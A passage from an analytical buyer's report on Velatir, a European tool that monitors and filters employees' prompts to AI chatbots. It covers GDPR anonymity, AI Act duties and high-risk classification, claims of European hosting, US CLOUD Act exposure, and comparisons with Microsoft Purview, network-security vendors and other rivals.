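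Deleting the list may not be enough. If the record shows that someone in the legal team used a contract-review tool at 21:40 on a Sunday, colleagues may know who was working. Velatir's optional directory helper adds further clues by sending department, office and coded staff groups. Suppose the consultancy's 240 employees work in 12 departments and two offices, an average of ten people per combination. If each person may or may not belong to each of five groups, there are 32 possible sets of group codes and 768 possible profiles. Many employees would have a unique profile, even if Velatir didn't know what the codes meant.

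In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the same pseudonymous data can be personal data for one organisation and not for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. The data remains personal for the employer, who has the staff directory and knows who uses which laptop.

"Anonymised" may only mean that Velatir removes names and numbers from the text of prompts. That would protect a client whose details an employee pasted, but not the employee. Velatir's list of what it always keeps does not include user names, which slightly supports the claim that the records are anonymous. But Velatir also says its data exports help customers answer GDPR requests from individuals, which would be difficult if it could not link any record to a person. The exports might only help with stored content or administrators' accounts, but an employer should treat the records as personal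 data unless Velatir shows otherwise.

A trial can test whether the records are anonymous. One employee sends a few harmless prompts at an agreed time, and an administrator who hasn't been told who it was tries to identify the sender from the dashboard and the company's own records. If the administrator succeeds, the records are not anonymous. If the administrator fails, someone with more information might still be able to identify the sender.

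The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation after the AI part of the same package became law, so employers should plan under the existing GDPR.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The AI part of that package is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, postponing some duties and relaxing one that already applied.

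The AI literacy duty, which covers every company that uses AI at work, has been softened. Article 4 originally required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what staff know and how they use the AI. Under the new text, companies need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

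The other main duties are in Article 26 of the AI Act and apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most of these systems are listed in Annex III, and the rules for those take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the new date. A consultancy that only uses chatbots to draft text has no Article 26 duties, but it would have some if its recruiters began using a high-risk tool.

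| Duty | Which AI systems | When | What Velatir contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | All | Now | Fulfils part and supplies evidence |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 | Leaves mostly untouched |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 | Supplies extra evidence |
| Inform workers and their representatives | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 | Leaves untouched |

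Velatir is most useful for meeting the AI Act's literacy requirement. A warning that explains why a prompt is risky can reasonably count as one of the employer's measures, and usage records can show which departments need training. The employer would still need other training, because warnings about leaks don't teach staff that AI can invent references.

The European Commission's official summary, *Article 26*, lists competent human oversight among the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. The overseer of a recruitment system has to understand its rankings and be able to override them, which is different from checking a prompt for passwords in Velatir. Velatir's older approval product could pause the recruitment system for human approval if a developer connected the two, but the employer would still have to choose and train the person who decides, and that person could still make mistakes.

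Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system itself generates, to the extent that they control those logs. Velatir's traces come from different software and leave out the text by default. They could help reconstruct an incident, but a company that kept them and deleted the recruitment system's own logs would break the rule.

Employers must inform workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system at the workplace. They must also tell people, such as job applicants, when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Velatir does not provide either notice, and no software can decide what to tell workers. Employers that install Velatir must also give notice of it under the GDPR.

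Velatir can help a company discover that it has such duties. If a recruiter starts ranking applicants with a general chatbot, the dashboard may show that the HR department uses the chatbot. By default, Velatir does not keep the text that would reveal the ranking, so someone has to ask the recruiter what they use the chatbot for.

National enforcement may lag behind these dates. According to Bird & Bird, as of May 2026 the Danish act supplementing the AI Act covered only enforcement of the rules on prohibited practices, and a general election had stalled the bill to replace it. Employers should still record their training, because the literacy duty applies directly.

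### When a manager uses the dashboard to rate employees

Annex III also covers employment. Point 4(b) includes AI systems intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. If a manager used Velatir's records to rate staff, the monitoring software might itself become a high-risk system.

The AI Act's rules for AI systems apply to Velatir only if it meets the Act's definition, which requires a system to infer from its input how to produce its output. Data Protector and the rules that match prompts by meaning almost certainly do this. A fixed list of forbidden websites or a count of how often someone opened ChatGPT probably does not, so the Act is less likely to cover ratings based on simple counts than ratings based on the Velatir agents' findings.

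The best guide to point 4(b) is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Such guidelines do not bind courts, and a final version may differ.

Several parts of the draft suggest that Velatir would be high-risk. The Act says "monitor and evaluate", but the European Commission reads the two as alternatives, so systematic monitoring is enough even if it does not affect anyone's pay. Behaviour includes following workplace rules, and Velatir checks whether staff follow their employer's rules on AI. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification.

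Under one of the Commission's exceptions, a system that stops information from going to the wrong recipient by flagging the problem is not high-risk if it alerts only the worker. Data Protector is very similar to such a system, but it logs its findings in a dashboard and can escalate them to a reviewer, so it falls outside this exception.

The main argument against classifying Velatir's product as high-risk is that classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets. The Act's definition of intended purpose covers instructions, technical documents and sales material. Velatir presents its product mainly as a tool to see AI use, control its cost and prevent leaks, and does not offer it for appraising staff. The European Commission says a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose does not include a use listed there.

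The draft also excludes systems that employers use purely to protect property and company assets, or exclusively to meet external legal obligations. A consultancy could argue that its confidential documents are assets and that the GDPR requires it to keep client data secure. This argument seems good for Data Protector but weaker for a dashboard that also shows who uses AI most, since that has little to do with protection.

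Both exclusions stop applying once the manager starts rating people, because the employer no longer uses the system only for protection. The employer may also take on the duties of a provider, which Article 25 of the AI Act assigns to a company that changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. It would then be responsible for risk management, technical documentation and an assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. It would need accuracy figures for the new use, and Velatir has not published any even for Data Protector's current use.

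Velatir would have to help the employer with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The version of Article 25 that the European Union adopted in July 2026 contains this exception. A buyer might welcome such a clause as a warning to its managers, but if they ignored it, the buyer would have to do the compliance work alone.

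How the manager uses the records therefore matters. A security officer who investigates one leaked password is still protecting the company. A manager who glances at a colleague's record once and remembers it at appraisal time is misusing the data, but the company probably hasn't changed the system's purpose. If the company sends managers a monthly list of employees ranked by rule violations and tells them to use it in appraisals, the system is probably high-risk. It may also be high-risk if the company scores staff on how much they use AI, though the company could argue that it is only counting use.

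The Act exempts some systems listed in Annex III from the high-risk rules, for example if they only prepare material for a human assessment. The Commission's example is a system that compiles attendance records that employees entered themselves, without scoring or flagging anyone. A system that produces a ranked list of violations would not qualify. The exemption also does not cover any system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or reliability. Giving each employee a risk score is profiling.

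Under the amended Article 111, the rules do not apply to high-risk systems placed on the market before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly after that date. Employers using Velatir's product, which is already on the market, may not be able to rely on this exemption, because Velatir has changed its software a great deal in a year. It is also unclear whether the exemption would protect an employer that later gives an old system a new purpose. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

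Velatir is probably not a high-risk system when a company uses it only to prevent leaks and manage AI tools, although the Commission's broad reading of "monitor" leaves some doubt. If the company regularly used the Velatir agents' findings to rate employees, the system would probably become high-risk and the company would become its provider under the Act.

The GDPR already restricts such ratings, because an employer that told staff it was monitoring them to prevent leaks has not told them it would use the data to appraise them. A company can avoid both problems by forbidding this use in its policy, giving managers only departmental totals, and letting only named security staff see individual records. It should also ask Velatir to state the product's intended purpose in writing, and check that the sales material is consistent with it.

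## Checking the claim of European infrastructure

Any prompt that Velatir evaluates passes through the companies that run its servers, all of which Velatir says are European. Its chief operating officer, Christian Møller, said in August that "sovereign cloud" often means American platforms "with a European label", and that Velatir had built on European-owned and hosted infrastructure "from the very beginning", as The Next Web reported.

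Velatir makes a narrower promise on its own pages. It writes in its documentation that it runs on "EU-based infrastructure", and its introduction for new customers describes the product as Velatir's own work, "built and hosted entirely within the EU". In May 2026 the home page carried the line "Built on EU infrastructure". These statements cover only location, so they could also describe a service hosted in Amazon's Frankfurt data centres. The claim about ownership comes from the August press coverage, in which Tech.eu wrote that Velatir had chosen not to use US hyperscalers. Velatir may have met this stricter standard all along without advertising it, but a buyer who cares about ownership should get that commitment into the contract.

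### Four questions about a "European" service

The word "European" can refer to several things, and a service can be European in one sense and American in another.

| Question | What a buyer should ask for |
|---|---|
| Where is the data? | The country of every server that stores or reads it, including backups |
| Who owns the companies that run the servers? | Their registered names and their parent companies |
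| Whose courts can order them to hand data over? | The countries where those companies and their parents do business |
| Which foreign suppliers does the service need? | A list of suppliers and what each one receives |

Data stored in Europe is often handled by companies owned elsewhere. ZITADEL, which sells login software, publishes a list of its subprocessors, the companies it uses to handle customers' data. The list includes Datadog, which monitors ZITADEL's systems and receives logs containing end-user data. Datadog keeps this data in the EU but is registered in the United States. A buyer who asked only where the data is stored would not learn that an American company handles it.

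Monitoring tools are easy to overlook because they aren't part of the product. *Cloud Sovereignty*, a blog post by Cycloid, which sells cloud management tools, points out that audit logs and deployment approvals often pass through outside software firms even when the main workload stays in place.

Even a European-owned company can be subject to courts outside Europe. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for data that the French host OVHcloud kept on servers in France, Britain and Australia. An Ontario court upheld the order in September 2025, partly because OVHcloud does business in Canada. OVHcloud and the German host Hetzner, two obvious choices for a European start-up, also run data centres in the United States.

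Almost every service fails a strict test that rules out foreign suppliers, because most of the chips that run AI models are designed in the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on exports of advanced chips and AI models to particular countries. According to CAISA (2026), a Danish research centre on AI in society, the Trump administration withdrew that plan in May 2025 and replaced it with export controls negotiated country by country. A European host that loses access to new chips can keep running the ones it has, so export controls put future supply at risk but don't expose anybody's prompts.

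### What American law allows

The main legal reason to care about ownership is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American investigators got a warrant for the emails in 2013, but Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case.

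Under the Act, communications and cloud providers subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. Investigators normally still need a judge's warrant to read content, based on good reason to believe that the content contains evidence of a crime, and the Act doesn't let the American government browse through foreign servers.

A provider in Europe may then have to choose which law to break. Article 48 of the GDPR recognises a foreign court's order to hand over personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The EU and the United States opened talks on an electronic evidence agreement in 2019 but had not reached one by the end of 2025.

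Data that a company deliberately sends to the United States raises a different problem. The GDPR allows such transfers if the European Commission has found that the destination protects personal data adequately. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two such findings about the United States, in 2015 and 2020. In 2020 it objected mainly to American surveillance law, which let intelligence agencies demand foreigners' communications from American providers without a warrant for each person and gave those foreigners no proper way to complain.

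The current arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023 and covers American companies that have signed up to its rules. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. The court refused on 3 September 2025, and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice the following month.

The framework remains valid unless the Court of Justice annuls it, but the General Court's 2025 judgment assessed it only as it stood in 2023. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed most members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one of the American bodies that the framework relies on to supervise the intelligence agencies. A company that sends personal data to an American AI provider should therefore have standard contractual clauses, the EU's template terms for transfers, ready as a second legal basis. The clauses wouldn't fully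 solve the problem, because the 2020 judgment requires companies using them to check whether American law undermines the protection they promise.

### The hyperscalers' reply

American cloud companies argue that Europeans exaggerate the danger. They point out that the CLOUD Act requires legal process and also applies to European companies with business in the United States, and that they challenge orders that conflict with local law. They also say customers can encrypt data with keys the provider doesn't hold.

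Available evidence suggests such access is rare for business customers. Amazon reports that since it began counting in 2020, it has not given the American government any content that a business or public body stored outside the United States. In June 2025, a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He could not guarantee it, but said it had never happened.

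These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders cannot fully check them. American law can forbid a provider from telling a customer about an order, and providers may publish the number of national security orders only in broad ranges. Still, a large secret flow of European business data would be hard to reconcile with Amazon's figure. An ordinary consultancy is much more likely to have a contract exposed by an employee pasting it into a personal chatbot account than by an American warrant. A defence supplier, or a law firm with a client under investigation in the United States, might reasonably weigh the risks differently.

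The hyperscalers have also built services for customers who remain worried. According to SW Hosting's *Who does your cloud obey?*, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle offer data centres in the EU, local staff, and regions isolated from the rest of their networks. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026 under separate German companies, and AWS lists that cloud's subprocessors separately from those of its other regions.

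SW Hosting, which sells competing services, objects that foreign law still applies if the provider is subject to it. Whether it applies here depends on who has "control" of the data. If Amazon in Seattle can make its German subsidiary hand over a file, an American court may well decide that Amazon controls the file. Amazon can answer that it designed the service so that its staff cannot read customers' content. That answer is fairly good for encrypted storage but weaker for software such as Velatir's, which has to read a prompt to judge it.

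In another kind of offer, a European company owns and runs the service but licenses the software from an American company. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software this way. In December 2025 it obtained SecNumCloud, a French security certificate that requires protection from non-European law and limits foreign shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. S3NS therefore does well on location, ownership and law, but it depends on Google for updates.

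Deloitte's *Cloud sovereignty* describes three European responses to this market: working with the hyperscalers on European terms, using local clouds, or keeping data in-house. Velatir says it chose local clouds. This is likely to be harder than using Amazon or Microsoft, as Møller said, because there are fewer suppliers. Deutsche Telekom, which sells cloud services itself, puts the American hyperscalers' share of the European market at 70–80%. Schaubroeck (2026) finds in *Sovereign AI*, a slide deck from the consultancy McKinsey, that they also dominate the options for hosting AI in Europe.

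### Velatir's hosting company and AI model

Velatir does not name its hosting company in its documentation, its store listings or the press coverage of its August round. In April 2026, neither its documentation index nor its website's sitemap included a page of subprocessors. This is weak evidence of a problem, since many suppliers put their list of subprocessors in the privacy policy or attach it to the contract. But until customers see Velatir's list, they have only its word for the claim of European ownership.

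| Question | Velatir's public answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Entirely in the EU | Countries, and where the backups are |
| Ownership | European | The names of the companies |
| Law | Data stays in "EU jurisdictions" | Whether the host does business in the United States |
| Foreign suppliers | Names several for signing and installing software | Who supplies and runs the AI model |

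The AI model matters most because it processes the prompts. In its older documentation, Velatir described "AI-powered evaluation" of requests against its policies. Neither the older nor the newer documentation names a model or the company that runs it.

Velatir likely uses one of three arrangements. It could run a publicly downloadable model on its own European servers. The prompts would then stay on those servers even if the model's developer were American or Chinese, because a downloaded model can run without a connection to its developer. Velatir could also pay a European AI company to evaluate prompts, which would add a subprocessor but keep the data with European companies. Or it could send prompts to an American company's model. That would contradict the claim that everything runs on European-owned infrastructure, unless Velatir meant only its own servers.

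The Firefox listing doesn't rule out the last arrangement. Velatir promises there that data goes "only to your configured Velatir endpoint—never to third parties", but this covers only where the extension sends data, not what the server then does with it. The server's host is also a third party, so Velatir can't have meant the promise quite literally.

A buyer can get further with a few requests:

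1. Ask for the subprocessor list, with each company's registered name, country, role and hosting location. ZITADEL's list shows that a small supplier can publish all of this.
2. Ask in writing which model evaluates prompts, who runs it and on whose servers.
3. Have the IT department look up the internet address of api.velatir.com, which the extension and desktop client contact by default. The public database of RIPE, the European registry of internet addresses, shows which company the address belongs to.
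4. Require notice before Velatir changes a subprocessor, with enough time to object.

If the address lookup leads to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, at least part of Velatir's claim is wrong. A European host would support the claim only for the server that first receives the data, which may pass the text on to others. The lookup may also lead to a company that protects websites from attack, rather than to the real host, and some of the largest of these companies are American. Velatir should be able to explain the result.

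FinTech Global reports that Velatir is certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The standard doesn't require European hosting, but it does require a company to manage the security risks of its suppliers, so a certified company should have a supplier list ready. The buyer should ask for the certificate and check that it covers the servers that evaluate prompts.

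Velatir also offers to let customers run the product on servers they choose. Its installation guide describes a setting that points the desktop client at a different server, which is consistent with that offer. Customers would then decide who hosts the data, but they would still need to know whether the software calls an outside AI model.

A supplier can change owners after the contract is signed. In November 2025 the American company Kyndryl announced plans to buy Solvinity, a Dutch firm that hosts part of the login system for Dutch government services, and Dutch politicians objected. The same could happen to Velatir's host, or to Velatir, whose investors will eventually want to sell their shares. A customer that requires European ownership should ask for the right to end the contract and have its data deleted if either company comes under non-European control.

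### What Microsoft for Startups shows

Velatir once welcomed help from Microsoft, one of the companies it now says it avoids. Velatir's *Building in Public* announced that the company had joined Microsoft for Startups, a programme that gives young companies credit for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, along with other help. Velatir expected "access to Azure infrastructure" and payments through Stripe without upfront costs, and wrote that this would help keep its prices low.

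The post is dated May with no year, but it is almost certainly from 2025. Velatir released its first software in May 2025, and the post describes testing a risk scoring system and adding ways to reach reviewers beyond email and Slack. The website lists the page as last changed on 17 October 2025, so the post can't be from 2026. The October date is not evidence of much else, because Velatir changed eight of its articles within five minutes that day, probably while moving them to a new site.

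Membership alone doesn't contradict Møller's claim, because a start-up can join for the advice or use the credit to test software with invented data. The remark about prices is harder to reconcile with it, because free credit lowers a company's costs only if it covers something the company would otherwise pay for. Velatir evidently expected to use Azure, or at least some paid service in the programme. Nothing published shows whether it did, or whether any such use involved customer data.

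If Velatir ran its early approval kit on Azure for a few months and then stopped, the phrase "from the very beginning" would be wrong, but a new customer would have little reason to mind because their prompts would be no less safe. Velatir could clear this up by stating whether Azure ever held customer data, when that stopped and whether any backups remain.

By October 2025, Velatir had also joined Inception, a programme run by the American chip company NVIDIA. It expected to receive tools, training and technical advice. Taking advice from NVIDIA doesn't give NVIDIA access to prompts.

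### Which suppliers see customer data

Velatir's documentation names several American companies, most of which never receive a prompt. For example, Velatir uses its DigiCert account to sign the Windows installer, which lets Windows confirm who made the program and that nobody has altered it since. Apple does a similar job on the Mac.

| Supplier | What it does | Customer data it receives | If it stopped |
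|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCert and Apple | Let computers verify Velatir's software | None from prompts | New versions might not install |
| Google, Microsoft and Mozilla | Distribute the browser extension | None from prompts | Updates would stop |
| Microsoft Intune or Jamf | Install the software, if the customer uses them | Details of devices | The customer would need another tool |
| Stripe | Takes payments, if Velatir still uses it | Billing details | Velatir would need another payment service |
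| Slack or Microsoft Teams | Carry messages to reviewers | Whatever the message contains | Reviewers could use the dashboard |
| Hosting company | Runs the servers | Prompts and records | The service would stop |
| AI model's operator | Evaluates prompts | Prompts | Evaluation would stop |

In principle, a company that signs or distributes software could help deliver a tampered version that reads everything. That would be far more drastic than handing over stored records, and avoiding the risk entirely would mean doing without Windows and macOS.

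Slack and Teams need a closer check because Velatir uses them for the prompts it considers risky. An example in the documentation shows a manager receiving only the notice "High-risk trace needs review". But in May 2026 Velatir advertised that reviewers could approve or reject requests "with context directly from Slack". If that context includes the prompt, flagging it could send a client's confidential clause from a European server to an American one. A company can avoid this by having reviewers work in Velatir's dashboard and sending them notices without prompt text. During a trial, it could check what the notices contain by submitting one test prompt that triggers a review.

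A supplier that sees no data can still disrupt a service by withdrawing. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft replied that it had not stopped or suspended its services to the court. The details remain disputed, but the case prompted many European organisations to consider what they would do if an American supplier cut them off. If DigiCert stopped serving Velatir, existing installations would probably keep working while Velatir found another company to sign its software. If Velatir lost its host, the service would stop until it moved to another.

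### A prompt sent to ChatGPT

Suppose the consultancy has approved ChatGPT, and an employee in Odense uses it to shorten a proposal to a client. Velatir's extension sends the text to a server in Europe, where Velatir's agents find nothing wrong. The browser then sends the prompt to OpenAI, an American company. When the answer arrives, the extension sends a copy to Velatir as well.

European hosting protects the copy at Velatir and the records of who used which tool and when. An American investigator could not get them by serving an order on Amazon or Microsoft, and would normally have to ask the Danish authorities for help. This protection is useful because records of a whole company's AI use reveal a lot about its business. But most of this data exists outside the consultancy only because it uses Velatir, so European hosting mainly limits a risk that the checking software creates.

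Hosting the checking software in Europe does not change what happens to a prompt once it has gone to OpenAI. Business customers can have OpenAI store their data in Europe, which changes where the data is but not who owns the company or whose courts it must obey. In May 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as part of a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. The order covered ordinary accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

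Velatir can keep a prompt from reaching OpenAI by blocking it in the browser. In the earlier example of 20,000 prompts a day, it would block at most the 576 that Data Protector flagged. If every prompt was meant for an American service, the other 19,424 (97%) would still go to the United States.

A company that wants its prompts to stay under European law also has to change its chatbot. It could approve only services that pass the same four questions, such as a model it runs on a European host, and use Gatekeeper to block the rest. That would work in the browser, where Velatir also covers the chatbot from the French company Mistral. The desktop client would add little, because all seven applications it supports come from American vendors (GitHub, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI).

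### The EU's sovereignty package

The European Commission wants to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology, and Velatir's founders are betting that customers do too. In August 2026 The Next Web described a technology sovereignty package that Brussels had spent the past year drafting. The part most relevant to Velatir is the planned Cloud and AI Development Act. Touch4IT's *Europe’s Technological Sovereignty and the Role of Private Cloud Infrastructure* forecast that the act would arrive in summer 2026 and include the EU's first legal definition of a "sovereign cloud" and rules for certifying providers.

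A proposal from that summer would be very unlikely to be law by December. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on the text first, and even the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved unusually fast, took eight months. Touch4IT also cites a resolution on technological sovereignty that the Parliament adopted in January 2026 by 471 votes to 68. The resolution shows strong political support but is not legally binding. Buyers have no EU definition in force that they can hold Velatir to, so they would have to write their own into the contract.

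The definition will probably be contentious. The EU has argued for years over whether the top level of its planned cloud security certificate should require protection from foreign law. In BeBeez's *Is European cloud sovereignty at an inflection point?* (2025), Dominique Tessier of the European Champions Alliance, which promotes European technology companies, said that large private companies such as Airbus and EDF were driving demand for a level with this requirement. A strict definition would exclude the hyperscalers' own services, but a looser one might let Amazon's Brandenburg cloud carry the same label as Velatir's host, making Velatir's main selling point harder to explain to customers.

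According to Cycloid, the Commission awarded a €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers in April 2026 under its Cloud Sovereignty Framework. The framework scores bidders on eight aims. The supply chain counts for 20% of the score, more than any other aim, while law and jurisdiction count for 10%. A company considering Velatir could use the framework as a checklist, although the Commission wrote it for cloud providers, not for software that runs on their servers.

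Velatir would therefore gain mostly indirectly. If more public bodies had to use certified clouds, a supplier already running on one could sell to them without moving its software. The standard could be demanding. Gart Solutions' *Digital sovereignty of Europe* defines a sovereign cloud as one whose data, metadata, operations and encryption keys all stay under a single jurisdiction's control. Velatir would have to name its host and its AI model to show that it qualified. Most private companies could still buy from anyone, so the package would change little for them except to give "sovereign" a definition that a supplier could fail to meet.

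## Choosing between Velatir and the alternatives

A company can do much of what Velatir offers in other ways. It can write a policy and train its staff, offer one good AI service and block the rest, or switch on controls it already pays for. If it wants to buy a new product, it can choose a large network-security company, a specialist such as Velatir, or a supplier of AI inventories. Most companies will combine two or three of these options, so the choice depends on how much each adds to what they already have.

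### Policies and approved AI services

Every company should start with a policy and training, partly because the AI Act requires it to support its staff's AI literacy. These may be enough for a small firm with little confidential data. But with these alone, a company learns only what staff choose to report and cannot block a prompt. At an assumed staff cost of €50 an hour, one hour of training for 300 people costs €15,000.

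Banning AI tools without offering an alternative is unlikely to work. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, cites an October 2024 Software AG survey of 6,000 knowledge workers. Half were using unapproved AI tools, and 48% said they would not stop even if their employer banned the tools. Some would probably stop after a warning from their manager, but many evidently found the tools too useful to give up.

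A company can pay for an approved AI service to give employees an alternative to unapproved tools. Without reading any prompts, it can see how staff use that service and block the addresses of others with a web filter. The filter misses AI sites that aren't on its list, and it doesn't stop an employee from pasting a client's contract into the approved service. This option suits firms whose staff mostly need a general chatbot.

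Prices vary widely. Sacra's *Langdock spend scales beyond headcount* puts Langdock, a German service that gives staff access to several AI models, at about €20 to €25 per user per month. That is €72,000 to €90,000 a year for 300 people, before charges for automated workflows. 2021.AI's *Pricing* gives €2 to €12 per chat user for GRACE but doesn't state the period. If those prices are monthly, 300 users would cost €7,200 to €43,200 a year. The price also depends on the size of the AI model and how heavily staff use it, so the lowest figure may leave out part of the cost.

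### The partnership with 2021.AI

Velatir and 2021.AI combined two of these options in April 2026. Under their partnership, GRACE supplies the approved AI service, and Velatir's Gatekeeper blocks employees from opening unauthorised ones. 2021.AI's chief executive, Mikael Muck, said this would protect organisations when staff use "non-sovereign AI solutions" outside GRACE.

The combination makes sense because each product lacks what the other provides. Gatekeeper can tell employees to stop using a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and GRACE gives them another one to use instead. The announcement mentions only Gatekeeper, so a buyer who also wants Velatir to look for sensitive content would need to ask whether the joint product includes Data Protector. 2021.AI has its own function, Chat Guardian, which scans prompts for personal data.

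The two companies may also be starting to compete. By November 2026, 2021.AI's *The Leading European AI Governance Platform* listed a function that detects and registers AI automatically, and a product called AI Security, described as offering "visibility, control, protection and oversight". AI Security could be Velatir's software under 2021.AI's name or 2021.AI's own product. A buyer should find out which before signing, because that determines who fixes faults and whether the blocking would keep working if the partnership ended.

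### Microsoft Purview and network security

Many companies already own some of the controls they need. Microsoft Purview is a set of tools for finding and protecting sensitive data. On company-managed computers, it can warn or block an employee who pastes or uploads content it recognises, such as card numbers or Danish personal identity numbers, to an AI website. In Microsoft's Edge browser, it can also check text that employees type into some of the main chatbots.

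Purview has an advantage with Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, which can search a company's files. If the company labels a file as confidential, Purview can stop Copilot from using its contents in an answer. Velatir's desktop client reads what passes between Word and Copilot, but Velatir doesn't describe any control over which files Copilot may open.

Purview's main functions come with E5, one of Microsoft's more expensive business licences. Companies on Business Premium, a cheaper licence limited to 300 users, can add Purview for a list price of $10 per user per month. That comes to $36,000 (about €31,000) a year for 300 people, and Microsoft charges for some functions by use. Purview therefore suits companies that mostly use Microsoft software and already have the licence. It is less attractive to a company that would have to buy it only to monitor chatbots, or whose staff use many small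 AI tools that Purview does not cover.

Network-security companies such as Netskope and Zscaler route a computer's web traffic through their own cloud, where they decrypt and inspect it. They see far more than Velatir's desktop client, which covers seven applications, and Netskope can tell an employee's private ChatGPT account from the company's. They can block a site, an account, an upload or a prompt. They normally give prices on request, and someone has to decide which traffic to leave encrypted. They are a reasonable choice for a company with its own security team, especially if it already uses such a service for other purposes, but both suppliers are American.

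There seems to be no published test that runs the same prompts through Purview, Netskope and Velatir, so a buyer has to run its own. The testing organisation CyberRatings.org has compared several network-security services on how well they stop malware and attacks, but a service could do well on that and still fail to recognise a confidential contract.

### Velatir and its closest rivals

Velatir's job advertisement *Demand Generation Manager* describes the company's buyers as the heads of security, IT and compliance at firms that have roughly 200 to 2,000 people and run 20 to 100 AI tools with little control over any of them. The product suits such firms well because they have too many tools to track in a spreadsheet but may not have the staff to run a large network-security system.

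The advertisement also states that Velatir sells "enablement rather than enforcement" and is a coach, not the police. The software can both coach and enforce. Velatir calls the same product "data loss prevention" in the Firefox store and sets new Data Protectors to Enforcer by default. A buyer who wants only coaching will have to change that setting.

Buyers should also check which Velatir agents they are getting. In its introduction to the product, Velatir promises automatic checks for HR compliance, brand safety, business risk, data protection and access, but its April 2026 documentation covers only data protection and access.

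Velatir's website has a pricing page, but its documentation, store listings and press coverage give no list price. Its reported revenue implies an average of about $5 per employee per month for a firm of 200, which is the best available guide. At that rate, covering 300 people would cost about $18,000 (€15,400) a year. Data Protector costs extra, and it is unclear from the average how many customers bought it.

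Several competitors do similar work. CultureAI, a British company, hosts its product in the UK and the EU and offers a free two-week assessment of a company's AI risk. Harmonic Security, also founded in Britain, checks prompts through a browser extension, as Velatir does. Singulr sells proof that a company's AI controls are working continuously. It runs on AWS, which rules it out for anyone who wants to avoid hyperscalers. The Next Web called sovereign AI for companies a "crowded pitch", and Velatir isn't the only European company among these competitors.

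Aguardic, which enforces company policies on messages and AI systems, publishes prices that help to check the estimate for Velatir. Its $1,299-a-month plan includes 100,000 evaluations, and each further thousand costs $8. If 300 people send ten prompts each on 21 working days, their 63,000 prompts a month fit within the plan. If the software also evaluates every reply, the total is 126,000 evaluations and the bill rises to $1,507, slightly more than $5 per person. The estimate for Velatir is therefore at least plausible.

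### Inventories and risk assessments

Some governance software only keeps a record of a company's AI systems, including who is responsible for each, what could go wrong and which legal duties apply. Saidot, which wrote about Tromsø with Velatir, is one supplier. Such software generally relies on people to register each system, so it would not reveal that an employee had pasted a contract into a free chatbot. It also doesn't intercept prompts, so it couldn't have blocked that one.

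Validaitor charges €490 per AI system per year, or €790 with features for discovering AI and working in teams. If each AI tool counts as a system, a firm with 20 tools would pay between €9,800 and €15,800, and one with 100 would pay at least €49,000. Registering only the tools that matter would cost less. IBM's *watsonx.governance purchasing options* lists a starting price of $3,500 a month, or $42,000 a year, for a risk and compliance module that one person can use at a time.

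Velatir suits a bank or a recruiter that has to document high-risk systems. A consultancy that only drafts text with chatbots could start with a spreadsheet. Velatir's device scan and extension could list the tools either kind of company uses, but someone would still have to assess them.

| Option | What the company sees | What it can stop | Yearly cost for 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and training | What staff report | Nothing directly | €15,000 in staff time per hour of training |
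| Approved AI service, others blocked | Use of that service | Visits to listed sites | From about €7,000 to €90,000 |
| Microsoft Purview | Sensitive content in Microsoft's applications and on supported AI sites | Pastes, uploads and some typed prompts | Nothing extra with E5; about €31,000 as an add-on |
| Network-security supplier | Most web traffic from managed computers | Sites, accounts, uploads and prompts | By quotation |
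| Velatir | AI applications, prompts and replies | Unapproved services and sensitive prompts | About €15,000, estimated |
| AI inventory | Systems that people register | Nothing | About €10,000 to €16,000 for 20 systems |

### Whether large suppliers will absorb the specialists

Large security companies have been buying start-ups in this field, and investors have kept funding new ones. Where a buyer did not publish the price, the amount comes from press reports.

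| Date | Company | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Noma Security | Raised money to secure AI systems and agents | $100 million |
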